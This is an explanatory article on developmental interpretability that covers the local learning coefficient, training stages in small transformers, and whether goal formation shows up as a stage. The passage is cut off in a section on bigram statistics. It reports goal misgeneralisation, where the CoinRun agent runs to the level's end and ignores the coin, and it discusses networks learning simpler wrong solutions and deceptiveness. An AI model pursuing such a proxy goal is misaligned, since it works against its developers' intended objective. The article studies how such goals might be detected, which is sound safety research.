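# What the developmental stages found in neural networks reveal about goals

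## How training is divided into stages by measuring complexity

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Researchers save copies of a network as it learns, divide the training run into stages, and work out what changed in each one. In an early stage, a language model may learn statistics about pairs of words, and in a later one it may learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a network comes to steer towards the wrong outcome, AI safety researchers would like to know when in training that happened, so they ask whether any of the stages found so far is the formation of a goal. To answer this, they need a definition of "stage" that does not depend on what they hope to see. The one in use comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed.

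A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A small research model has perhaps three million. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. For a model that predicts text, the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right word and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Training by stochastic gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss on that batch changes with each parameter (the gradient), and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training.

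A stage is a period of training in which the network keeps one kind of solution or builds the next, and a transition is the comparatively fast change from one stage to the next. Some papers call stages "phases". The loss alone is a poor guide to stages and transitions, because two checkpoints with the same loss can compute their answers in quite different ways. It would help to also measure how complicated the current solution is. The number of parameters cannot measure this, because it stays fixed throughout training.

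### The local learning coefficient

Researchers instead use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted from a global version in Watanabe's work. Roughly, the LLC measures complexity by counting how many nearby parameter settings do almost as well as the current one. A solution is complex if every parameter must be set precisely, and simple if many parameters can vary with little effect on performance, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

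To make this exact, take a set of parameters w* at a local minimum of the loss, where no small change makes things better. Choose a tolerance ε and collect all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. They fill some volume V(ε). Tighten the tolerance and the volume shrinks. The LLC, written λ, is the exponent that governs how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ, for small ε.

In some cases the formula also has a logarithmic factor, which matters less. With two parameters, the volume is an area. Suppose the loss near the minimum is w₁² + w₂². The settings within tolerance ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second parameter has no effect. The settings within tolerance then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Losses with other shapes give other values of λ.

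| Loss near the minimum | Area within tolerance ε grows as | λ | Area left when ε falls to one sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 | one sixteenth |
| w₁² (w₂ unused) | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | one quarter |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | one quarter |
| w₁² · w₂⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | one half |

So the LLC is something like a count of the parameters in use, with each fully used parameter contributing one half. An unused parameter contributes nothing, and one that affects the loss only through its fourth power contributes a quarter. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve an already small error.

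The LLC measures how quickly the low-loss region around a solution shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered, which is slightly different from how wide or flat the valley is. The loss 100w₁² + 100w₂² describes a much narrower valley than w₁² + w₂², but both have an LLC of 1 because the area shrinks at the same rate in both. Curvature affects the constant c but does not change the exponent.

For a real network nobody can compute the volume directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Starting at a checkpoint w*, a program takes many small steps through the parameter space. Each step has three parts: a push down the gradient of the loss, a pull back towards w*, and a random jolt. The name for this sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. The program records the loss at each step and averages, and the estimate is

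λ̂ = nβ × (average loss near w* − loss at w*).

Here n is the number of data points, and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly sampling is weighted toward low loss. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n. All logarithms are natural.

The two-parameter case shows why this works. Without the pull towards w*, the sampler would visit a setting with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). If the loss is a·w₁², the average of nβ·a·w₁² under that distribution is exactly 1/2, whatever the value of a. A larger a makes the loss rise faster but keeps the sampler closer to the minimum, and the two effects cancel. For a fourth power, the average is 1/4. The contributions from the two parameters add up to the exponents in the table.

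The accuracy of LLC estimates is hard to check because the exact value is known for very few models. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, are one exception, and Lau and colleagues found that the estimates matched theoretical values in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they had no true value to compare with, so they compared training runs instead. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and better test accuracy. Most later work uses the LLC in this relative way, comparing one checkpoint with another.

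### Free energy and the critical sample size

The argument for using complexity to identify stages comes from Bayesian learning, which differs from gradient descent. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings and never settles on one. The initial distribution is called the prior. As examples arrive, the learner shifts probability towards the settings that made those examples likely, and the distribution after n examples is called the posterior.

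Consider how much of the posterior falls in one region of parameter space, around a solution with loss L and coefficient λ. The fit of the solution contributes a factor of exp(−nL). The room around the solution matters too: after n examples, settings whose loss is more than roughly 1/n above the best in the region have lost most of their weight, and the volume that remains is about (1/n)^λ. Multiply the two, take minus the logarithm, and the result is the free energy of the region:

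F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability. Free energy has a term that penalises error, which grows in proportion to the number of examples n, and a term that penalises complexity, which grows only with log n. As n increases, the posterior therefore shifts from a simple but rather inaccurate solution to an accurate but complex one.

The point at which the preference switches follows from setting two free energies equal. Let solution 1 be simple with the higher loss, and solution 2 complex with the lower loss. Then

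nL₁ + λ₁ log n = nL₂ + λ₂ log n,

which rearranges to

n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (L₁ − L₂).

Suppose the simple solution has a λ of 10, the complex one has a λ of 30, and the loss gap is 0.05. The right-hand side is then 20/0.05 = 400, and n/log n reaches 400 when n is about 3,230. The switch is abrupt because free energy is on a logarithmic scale, where a modest difference means very large odds. At 3,000 examples the odds are about 25,000 to one in favour of the simple solution, and at 3,500 they are about 130,000 to one in favour of the complex one. A Bayesian learner whose data grows steadily would appear to stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. Watanabe's theory thus predicts stages, at least for this kind of learner and where the alternatives are few and distinct.

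### The first test, on small autoencoders

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction on a network small enough to analyse completely. It was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input consisted of six numbers, only one of them non-zero at a time, which the network compressed to two. Its main weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one for each input number. In the good solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon, either a hexagon that represents all six numbers or a pentagon that ignores one of them.

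Chen and colleagues derived the loss and λ exactly for these two solutions. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because representing the sixth input fixes three parameters that were free before (two coordinates of an arrow and one bias), and each adds one half. The two-term formula would put the switch near 445 examples. Correcting for the prior, which counts against the hexagon's larger weights, moves it to 601. Chen and colleagues then sampled from the actual posterior at many values of n, using ten datasets for each, and found that the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

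That is good agreement for a formula that strictly holds only as n goes to infinity. The terms it neglects can still matter at small n, and here they moved the answer by a third.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also studied ordinary training. They started gradient descent near a crude four-cornered solution so that the runs would pass through several solutions in reasonable time. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. The level stretches matched polygon solutions from their classification, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. This was the first direct evidence that the LLC could mark the stages of a network trained in the usual way.

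### From plateaus to stage boundaries

Larger networks do not change in such clear steps. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One was a language model with about three million parameters, and the other was a model with about 50,000 parameters that performs regression on examples in its input. They expected these models to change gradually, with only brief pauses between changes. The changes take up most of the training, so the plateaus serve as the boundaries between stages, whereas in the autoencoder short changes separated long plateaus.

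To divide training into stages, the researchers estimate the LLC at a series of checkpoints and fit a smooth curve through the estimates. They compute the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of training time, because development slows down as training goes on. They mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero or reaches a minimum close to zero. Each stage runs from one boundary to the next, and the LLC may rise or fall during it. This method gave five stages for the language model, including one in which it forms the circuit that lets it copy patterns from earlier in its input.

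Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the division into stages depends on how the checkpoints are spaced, how much smoothing is applied, whether time is measured on a logarithmic scale, and how close to zero counts as zero. Once these are fixed, the procedure requires no further judgment. The results were also fairly repeatable. Five language models with different random starts all went through the first four stages, though in three of them the last stage split into more pieces. Five regression models all showed the same five stages.

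The LLC can reveal changes that don't appear as drops in the loss. The loss can fall steadily through a change of method if the new method takes over gradually while the old one is still improving. A network can also simplify its solution without predicting any better, in which case the LLC falls but the loss does not. Two of the four boundaries in the regression model were clearly visible in the loss curve, but those in the language model were not. Hoogland and colleagues also computed the usual measures of curvature for the regression model, and these detected only one of the four boundaries.

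The rule's main attraction is that it can be applied without knowing in advance what the network will learn. But researchers cannot tell from a plateau what has changed, so they still have to inspect the network's behaviour and internals on each side of a boundary to interpret the stage. Small developments may also leave no mark on the curve, which makes the absence of a boundary weak evidence that nothing happened.

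### Measuring one part at a time

The refined LLC addresses part of this problem. George Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to follow single attention heads, the units in a transformer that move information from one position in the input to another. The calculation is the same as before, except that the sampler changes only the weights of the chosen part and keeps all others at their checkpoint values. The result is the complexity of that part given the rest of the network. Plotting the refined LLC for each head can show one head developing while its neighbours stay the same, which a single curve for the whole network would hide. Researchers can also refine the LLC by data, measuring the loss on a particular kind of input such as computer code.

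A susceptibility goes one step further and measures how a part responds when the data changes. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, took the idea from physics, where the magnetic susceptibility of a material is its response to a small external field. Here the small disturbance is a change in the data mixture: replace a fraction h of the ordinary text with, say, legal text. The measured quantity, φ, is the extra loss that comes from moving the weights of one part and holding the others fixed, which is the same quantity that underlies the refined LLC. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ. This makes it roughly the rate of change of the refined LLC as the data shifts. There is no need to run the sampler again on the new mixture, because the susceptibility equals a covariance under the original one:

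χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the difference between the loss on the new data and the loss on the old. One run of the sampler yields the susceptibilities for many different shifts, down to a single word in a single context. Baker and colleagues read the sign, after subtracting an average, as follows: a negative value means that the part helps to predict that word there, and a positive value means that it works against it.

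Together, the susceptibilities of all the parts form a fingerprint of how the network handles a given word in its context. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the fingerprint has 16 entries, one for each attention head of a three-million-parameter model. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed 780,000 such fingerprints for Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters, and found that they cluster by patterns in the text, such as sentence openings, mathematics and code-like syntax. The method's definition isn't limited to text, but the underlying theory assumes a loss of the kind described above and had to be extended to cover agents that learn from reward.

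### Objections to the method

The most basic objection is that nobody trains networks by Bayesian inference. The free energy formula describes where the posterior concentrates as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through parameter space. In the autoencoder study, for example, the posterior is already more concentrated around the hexagon than the pentagon at 1,000 examples, but Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon when they trained on datasets of that size. A high ridge in the loss may separate two solutions, which can keep gradient descent at one of them even as the posterior shifts to the other.

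Chen and colleagues reply with a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that each transition in training should have a Bayesian transition behind it, between the same two solutions, though not every Bayesian transition needs to occur in training. Their own transitions mostly fit, apart from two at very small n where the analysis was inconclusive. The transformer results fit less well. In the standard account, complexity rises as loss falls, but Hoogland and colleagues found whole stages in which the LLC falls. A fall at constant loss is consistent with the formula, because it lowers the free energy, but they call a full account of such stages an open problem. The theory therefore seems to motivate the stage divisions without proving them. The evidence for the divisions is that most of the boundaries coincide with changes that other measurements pick up independently. This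 is a correlation, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the search for a causal link to future work.

The LLC is also defined at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint in the middle of training is not at one. The sampler could therefore move from the checkpoint to points with lower loss and return a negative complexity. Chen and colleagues did get negative values for their simplest polygon solutions, but the cause was the sampler's step size, and the ordering of the solutions was still correct. A stronger pull back towards the checkpoint can keep the sampler from drifting to lower losses, and with a strong enough pull Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training. It is not settled why those estimates should be meaningful. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current parameters are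 at a local minimum.

The pull also requires a choice, because it determines how large a neighbourhood counts as "near". As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains, the coefficient of a neighbourhood is the smallest of the coefficients at the points inside it. A wider neighbourhood can therefore include a simpler solution nearby, in which case the coefficient measures that solution's complexity instead.

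The estimate also depends on the remaining settings. If the steps are too large, it diverges, and if they are too small, it has not converged by the time sampling ends. Settings that work well on the final checkpoint can fail on early ones. Hoogland and colleagues also departed from the recommended temperature to keep sampling stable. In the factor nβ, they replaced the dataset size with the batch size, which was 100 for the language model, so the factor came to about 22. An average loss 0.5 above the checkpoint's then gives an estimate of about 11. Such estimates can be used to compare checkpoints under the same settings, but they should not be taken as values of the theoretical LLC. Estimating the curve for this one small model took around 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which limits how thoroughly anyone can check alternative settings.

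Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested the samplers used to estimate the LLC. They built deep linear networks with exactly known LLCs, in sizes up to 100 million parameters, and ran five sampling algorithms on them over a range of step sizes. All five could produce estimates that were correct on average at some step size. But with plain SGLD, the sampler used for the original estimator and the transformer stages, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was near zero. Variants that adapt the step to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking solutions by complexity, which is what dividing training into stages requires. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of these variants, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, partly because it fails visibly when the step size is wrong, whereas plain SGLD can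 return a plausible but inaccurate number with no warning. On the attention heads of a four-layer language model, where no true values exist, the recommended sampler gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not.

They found that plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical solutions but consistently too low at the simplest ones. This bias would make a real fall in complexity look larger than it is, so the size of a drop in the older LLC curves should be read with some caution. The bias would be less likely to produce a drop where there was none.

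Even with the benchmark, there is still no theoretical explanation for why local sampling works as well as it does. Existing proofs that these samplers converge assume that the gradient of the loss does not grow too fast, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption fails for deep linear networks of two or more layers. Deep linear networks are also only one family of models, and samplers that work well on them may not work well on a transformer, let alone on an agent that learns from reward. A boundary in an LLC curve is most convincing when it still appears with a different sampler and random seed, and when the network's behaviour changes at the same point in training.

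## What would make a stage goal-like, and why such stages were expected

### Why researchers expected goals to form in stages

The idea that goals might appear as stages dates from the start of developmental interpretability. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed to detect structural changes during training, trace each one to a subset of the weights, and work out how it fits into the rest of the network. Other researchers would then know when and where to look. In the ideal case, developers could "prevent the formation of misaligned values or dangerous capabilities (like deceptiveness)", or stop training when they saw such a transition. The entry *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* in Shallow Review, a survey of safety research, describes the aim similarly.

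This plan only works if goals form fairly suddenly. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* took as its working hypothesis that enough of a network's knowledge and computation, though not all of it, emerges in transitions to make them a good way to organise research. The supporting examples were all abilities or pieces of knowledge, not goals. They included induction heads (attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it) and the chess knowledge that the game-playing program AlphaZero acquired in training. The idea that values also form in stages seems to have been extrapolated from such examples. If training builds other structures in stages, it may build whatever steers the network's behaviour in the same way.

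Sudden changes also matter most for safety, because they come without the warning developers get when behaviour shifts gradually and they can see where it is heading in time to respond.

### When a simpler, wrong solution wins

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, gave a more specific reason to worry about what forms early in training. Even if a developer describes the desired behaviour perfectly in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and the training data single out this behaviour as the best possible one, a network might instead learn a heuristic that complies on most training inputs. Following the specifications exactly may require the network to represent many edge cases and subtle moral distinctions, while the heuristic could use far fewer parameters.

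The free energy formula makes this precise. Let the wrong solution have loss L_w and complexity λ_w, and let the intended one have loss L_i and complexity λ_i. The wrong solution has the lower free energy, so a Bayesian learner prefers it, as long as

λ_i − λ_w > (n / log n) × (L_w − L_i).

This rearranges the condition for a switch between two solutions. The learner prefers the wrong solution as long as the complexity it saves outweighs its extra loss, which counts for more as n grows. Suppose the wrong solution's λ is lower by 20, and the two solutions differ on one example in a hundred, where the wrong one's loss is 0.1 higher. Its extra loss is then 0.001 on average, and the learner prefers it until n reaches about 248,000. If they differ on only one example in a thousand, the learner prefers it until n reaches about 3 million.

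If no training example distinguishes the two solutions, the extra loss is zero and the inequality holds for every n. The odds in favour of the simpler solution then grow roughly as n raised to the power λ_i − λ_w, so more data of the same kind only increases them. If some of the data do distinguish the solutions, training could pass through a stage with the wrong solution and later move to the intended one, with a rise in the LLC. The argument gives no reason to expect that second transition without such data.

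Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this a proof of concept. It assumes that gradient descent favours roughly the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. Their evidence is that in-context regression models approach a simpler solution before settling on a more complex one. They also point out that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, needs further theory because those actions determine what data the agent sees.

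Even if one accepts the Bayesian picture, the argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that the wrong solution has the lower λ, which is plausible for a crude heuristic, but someone would have to measure λ in each case. Second, a "solution" here is any region of parameter space with a certain loss and complexity, so a network that has learned a bad habit fits the definition as well as one that pursues a bad goal.

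### Goal misgeneralisation and the CoinRun agent

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case of a wrong solution with no extra loss. Its agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. A program generates levels with varied layouts, but throughout training the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably.

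Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an outcome other than the intended one. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had coincided, so pursuing either one earned the same reward.

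When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. This is what the inequality would suggest, since even a few distinguishing levels give the wrong solution some extra loss. But Langosco and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either solution, and they mention another possible reason for learning the wrong target. A proxy such as progress to the right may give more frequent feedback than a single coin at the end, which would make the proxy easier to learn even if it is not simpler.

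It is natural to describe this agent as wanting to reach the end of the level. Whether it has a goal in any stronger sense depends on how we define a goal.

### Four tests of a goal

The literature on goal-directedness contains no agreed definition, but four requirements cover most of what researchers look for:

1. **Convergence.** The agent reaches the same outcome from varied starting points and around obstacles.
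2. **Prediction.** An objective predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations better than a fixed rule does.
3. **Editing.** The network contains a representation of the target, and editing that representation redirects the agent.
4. **Comparison.** The network compares possible outcomes before it acts.

A goal may have formed during a stage if the network failed some of these tests at the beginning of the stage and passes them at the end. The more of them it passes, the stronger the case. Researchers can check convergence and prediction from the network's behaviour alone, but editing and comparison require knowledge of its internals.

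**Convergence** distinguishes an agent that steers towards an outcome from one that has memorised a route. A memorised route fails when the start moves or something blocks the way. The CoinRun agent handles obstacles well, since it reaches the end of levels with many different layouts. But it always starts at the left, so the experiment provides little evidence about varied starting points.

**Prediction** has the most developed mathematics. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The function yields a prediction of how an agent that pursues it would act. In the case of a single decision, the predicted probability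 of action a in situation s is

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a in s),

where β sets how consistently the agent picks the better action. MEG is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the agent's real actions, at the best value of β, minus the same average for a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese to its left half the time and to its right the other half. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, which gives a predicted rate of 80% as well. The average log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

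A variation on the example shows why the test needs new situations. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right gets it every time and scores the full 0.69 for pursuing cheese. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the same mouse with the same policy (the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes) scores 0. In CoinRun, too, an observer who saw only the training levels would have had excellent evidence that the agent was after the coin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the situations in which it is measured, and suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour when those situations change.

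MEG also depends on which outcomes the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the actions themselves, any agent that acts without randomness gets the maximum score, because it can always be described as aiming to do whatever it does. The prediction test therefore compares the objective with a fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison in a small gridworld, using a method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. They calculated how probable an agent's path was if it was heading for one of the squares, and if it was following one of many fixed policies. For an agent that kept going to the old location after the goal had moved, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999. For an agent that had memorised a path and got stuck when started somewhere new, it was 0.07.

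It is less clear how the CoinRun agent would do. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. They conclude that its objective was to move right. But "go right and avoid hazards" could equally be a fixed rule, and an agent that goes past every candidate destination gives little evidence of having a destination. A maze version of the experiment gives stronger evidence of one. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The way to a corner through a maze often leads away from it, so a preference for one direction would not be enough to get there.

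**Editing** is a way to look for causes of behaviour inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network that finds cheese in mazes, and identifies 11 of its channels (sets of internal values laid out like a map) that track the cheese's location. The researchers changed these values to point at another square and measured how likely the agent was to take the path there. The normalised probability, averaged over all squares in mazes 13 squares wide, was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. This is good evidence that the network contains a partial representation of its target that affects its behaviour.

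The test requires an edit because a representation of a target may have no influence on what the agent does. In the CoinRun agent, for example, one output of the network (the actor) picks actions, and another (the critic) estimates future reward and is used to train the actor. The critic's values were highest just to the left of the end wall, and the presence of a coin did not change them significantly. Someone who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent's target was the wall, yet the actor went straight through it. The same caution applies to probes, simple models that read information out of a network's internal values. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to decode an agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans several steps ahead, then compares them with its actions. This shows whether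 the behaviour is consistent with the decoded plan, but showing that the plan produces the behaviour would require a further intervention.

**Comparison** is the most demanding test and comes from the theory of learned optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the optimiser is the person who searched for its design, not the cap. Likewise, training can search for a policy that reaches the coin, and the resulting policy may do no searching itself. When training does produce an optimiser, the paper calls this mesa-optimisation. It uses the term inner alignment for the problem of getting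 that optimiser to have the intended objective.

Few networks come close to passing this test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network trained on a puzzle in which some mistakes are irreversible. They found an internal plan that has a causal effect on behaviour and predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps, and the network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. This looks a lot like deliberation, but it does not by itself prove that the network weighs one outcome against another. There is no such evidence for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can happen without it. An agent can therefore cause the trouble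 that worries safety researchers while failing the comparison test, which is a reason not to require a stage to pass that test before calling it goal-like.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internals. One of its arguments is that any goal can be described in more or less detail, and it is unclear what would make one description right. An agent that goes to cheese might be pursuing cheese, yellow objects, or cheese in mazes of a certain size. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find *the* goal of a network. It is less of a problem when comparing two named outcomes, such as the coin and the end of the level, because a researcher can separate the two and see which one the agent goes for. The test still covers only the alternatives that the researcher thought to separate.

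Early checkpoints pose a more practical difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, whatever it is directed towards. A half-trained agent that bumps into walls will fail the convergence test. If it passes a thousand training steps later, it may have acquired a goal, or it may have learned to get around walls. Tests with routes easy enough for even a clumsy agent to show a preference between two outcomes would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

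### Whether a complexity measure could show a goal

None of the four tests involves complexity, and the LLC is a single number that does not identify what a network has learned. In some cases two opposite goals must have exactly the same LLC.

For example, an agent might be in a room that is symmetric from left to right, with equal rewards in the left and right corners. In a minimal version, the agent has one parameter w and goes right when w is positive and left when it is negative. The loss is (w² − 1)², so the two best solutions are w = 1 and w = −1. The loss is quadratic close to each of them, so λ is 1/2 at both.

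The argument extends to larger networks if the architecture is symmetric too. Then every network that steers the agent to the left corner has a mirror image that steers it to the right, obtained by swapping parameters or reversing their signs. These operations preserve distances and volumes in parameter space, and because the task is symmetric, they also preserve the loss. For every tolerance ε, the set of nearby settings within that tolerance therefore has the same volume around both networks, so λ must be the same. If the prior is also symmetric, the free energies are equal, and the theory gives no reason to expect one goal over the other. If training took the agent from one corner to the other, the LLC would start and finish at the same value.

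Most real alternatives are not mirror images of each other. In 2026, researchers studied a gridworld agent whose two behaviours were going to a fixed corner and going to a movable piece of cheese. No symmetry turns one behaviour into the other, so their LLCs can differ. Susceptibilities can distinguish even mirror images. If more episodes start on the left, a left-seeking network and its mirror image will generally respond differently, even though their LLCs are equal.

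Researchers also disagree about whether a low LLC means a solution is simple in the ordinary sense, which matters for the claim that training favours simple but wrong goals. Joar Skalse, who co-authored *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the two have no necessary connection. He considered a machine that learns polynomials, in which some coefficients are the product of several parameters. A complicated polynomial can then have a lower λ than a simple one because of how it is built from the parameters. He argued that what a learner favours depends on its prior and on the map from parameters to functions, both of which singular learning theory leaves unspecified.

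Daniel Murfet, one of the proponents of developmental interpretability, replied that he was not sure the polynomial example worked as stated, but agreed that one could construct such a case. He said the LLC measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution within a given model, and was never meant to measure simplicity independently of the model. He also accepted that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and that some introductory posts had given readers the wrong impression. He saw the theory's value at that point in helping researchers understand transitions and the structures that emerge in them, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful for this. Other defenders called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to track simplicity reasonably well in real networks. Skalse expected this too, but insisted that it was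 an extra assumption that the theory does not prove.

The two sides ended up closer than the post's title suggests, and their agreement limits the argument about wrong goals. People find "go right" simpler than "find the coin", but the λ of "go right" depends on the network. In the same discussion, Skalse suggested that differences between architectures could strongly affect how likely a model is to learn goal-directed behaviour in a given training setup. To apply the inequality to a particular network, someone must first estimate λ for both candidate solutions.

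The formula may also be inaccurate at realistic amounts of data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob warns that the formula's errors could be very large for networks with many parameters and finite data. In the exchange with Skalse, Murfet said that only experiments can settle this, and he left open whether the formula would be useful for large language models.

Finally, goals might form gradually. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists this among the ways the research programme could fail, because large structures such as induction heads might form in transitions while a network acquires almost everything else gradually, with no clear marker. In a review of the post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that transitions should be the central object of study and would have put more weight on how networks generalise.

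The experiments of Langosco and colleagues give some reason to take gradual goal formation seriously, because they suggest that an agent can pursue a target to varying degrees. Even the CoinRun agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed fewer coins than an agent that could not see them would have. In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in regions of different sizes near the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese was placed anywhere in the maze, but agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. These experiments compare finished agents, so they do not show how any one agent changed during training. If the balance between two targets shifts just as gradually during training, the LLC curve may have no boundary marking the change, and researchers would have to run the behavioural tests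 at checkpoints within stages as well as before and after them.

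## Stages in small language models: word pairs, phrases and induction heads

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a small language model into stages. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, and no MLP layers, which ordinary transformers also have. They chose this design because Catherine Olsson and others had already found induction heads in such models, which gave them a known structure to compare with their stages. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, code, academic papers and other text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to each of the 5,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

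Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve to locate the boundaries between stages. To find out what happened within each stage, they computed other measures at the checkpoints and looked for any that changed during that stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model acquired | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone | Bigram score |
| Common phrases | 900–6,500 | Use of word position, frequent phrases | Loss without position information, n-gram score |
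| Previous-token heads | 6,500–8,500 | First part of the induction circuit | Previous-token score |
| Induction heads | 8,500–17,000 | The rest of the circuit | Prefix-matching score, in-context learning score |
| Final stage | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing found | None of the measures |

### Word pairs and common phrases

An easy way to predict the next token is to look only at the current one. If "States" follows "United" 60% of the time in the training data, a predictor that sees only "United" can do no better than give "States" a probability of 0.6. Frequencies like this are called bigram statistics, and the bigram score measures how closely the model's predictions match them. It is the average over many contexts of

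−Σ q(v | u) log p(v | context),

where u is the current token, q(v | u) is how often token v follows u in the data, p is the model's probability for v, and the sum runs over all v. The score is lowest when p equals q, and its value is then the entropy of the bigram statistics.

The model's score came closest to this minimum around step 900, when it was 0.3 nats higher. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.) At that point the model gave next tokens, on a geometric average, about 74% of the probability that the bigram statistics give them. The score then got worse, as we would expect if the model was starting to use more of the text, since its predictions would then move away from the bigram statistics.

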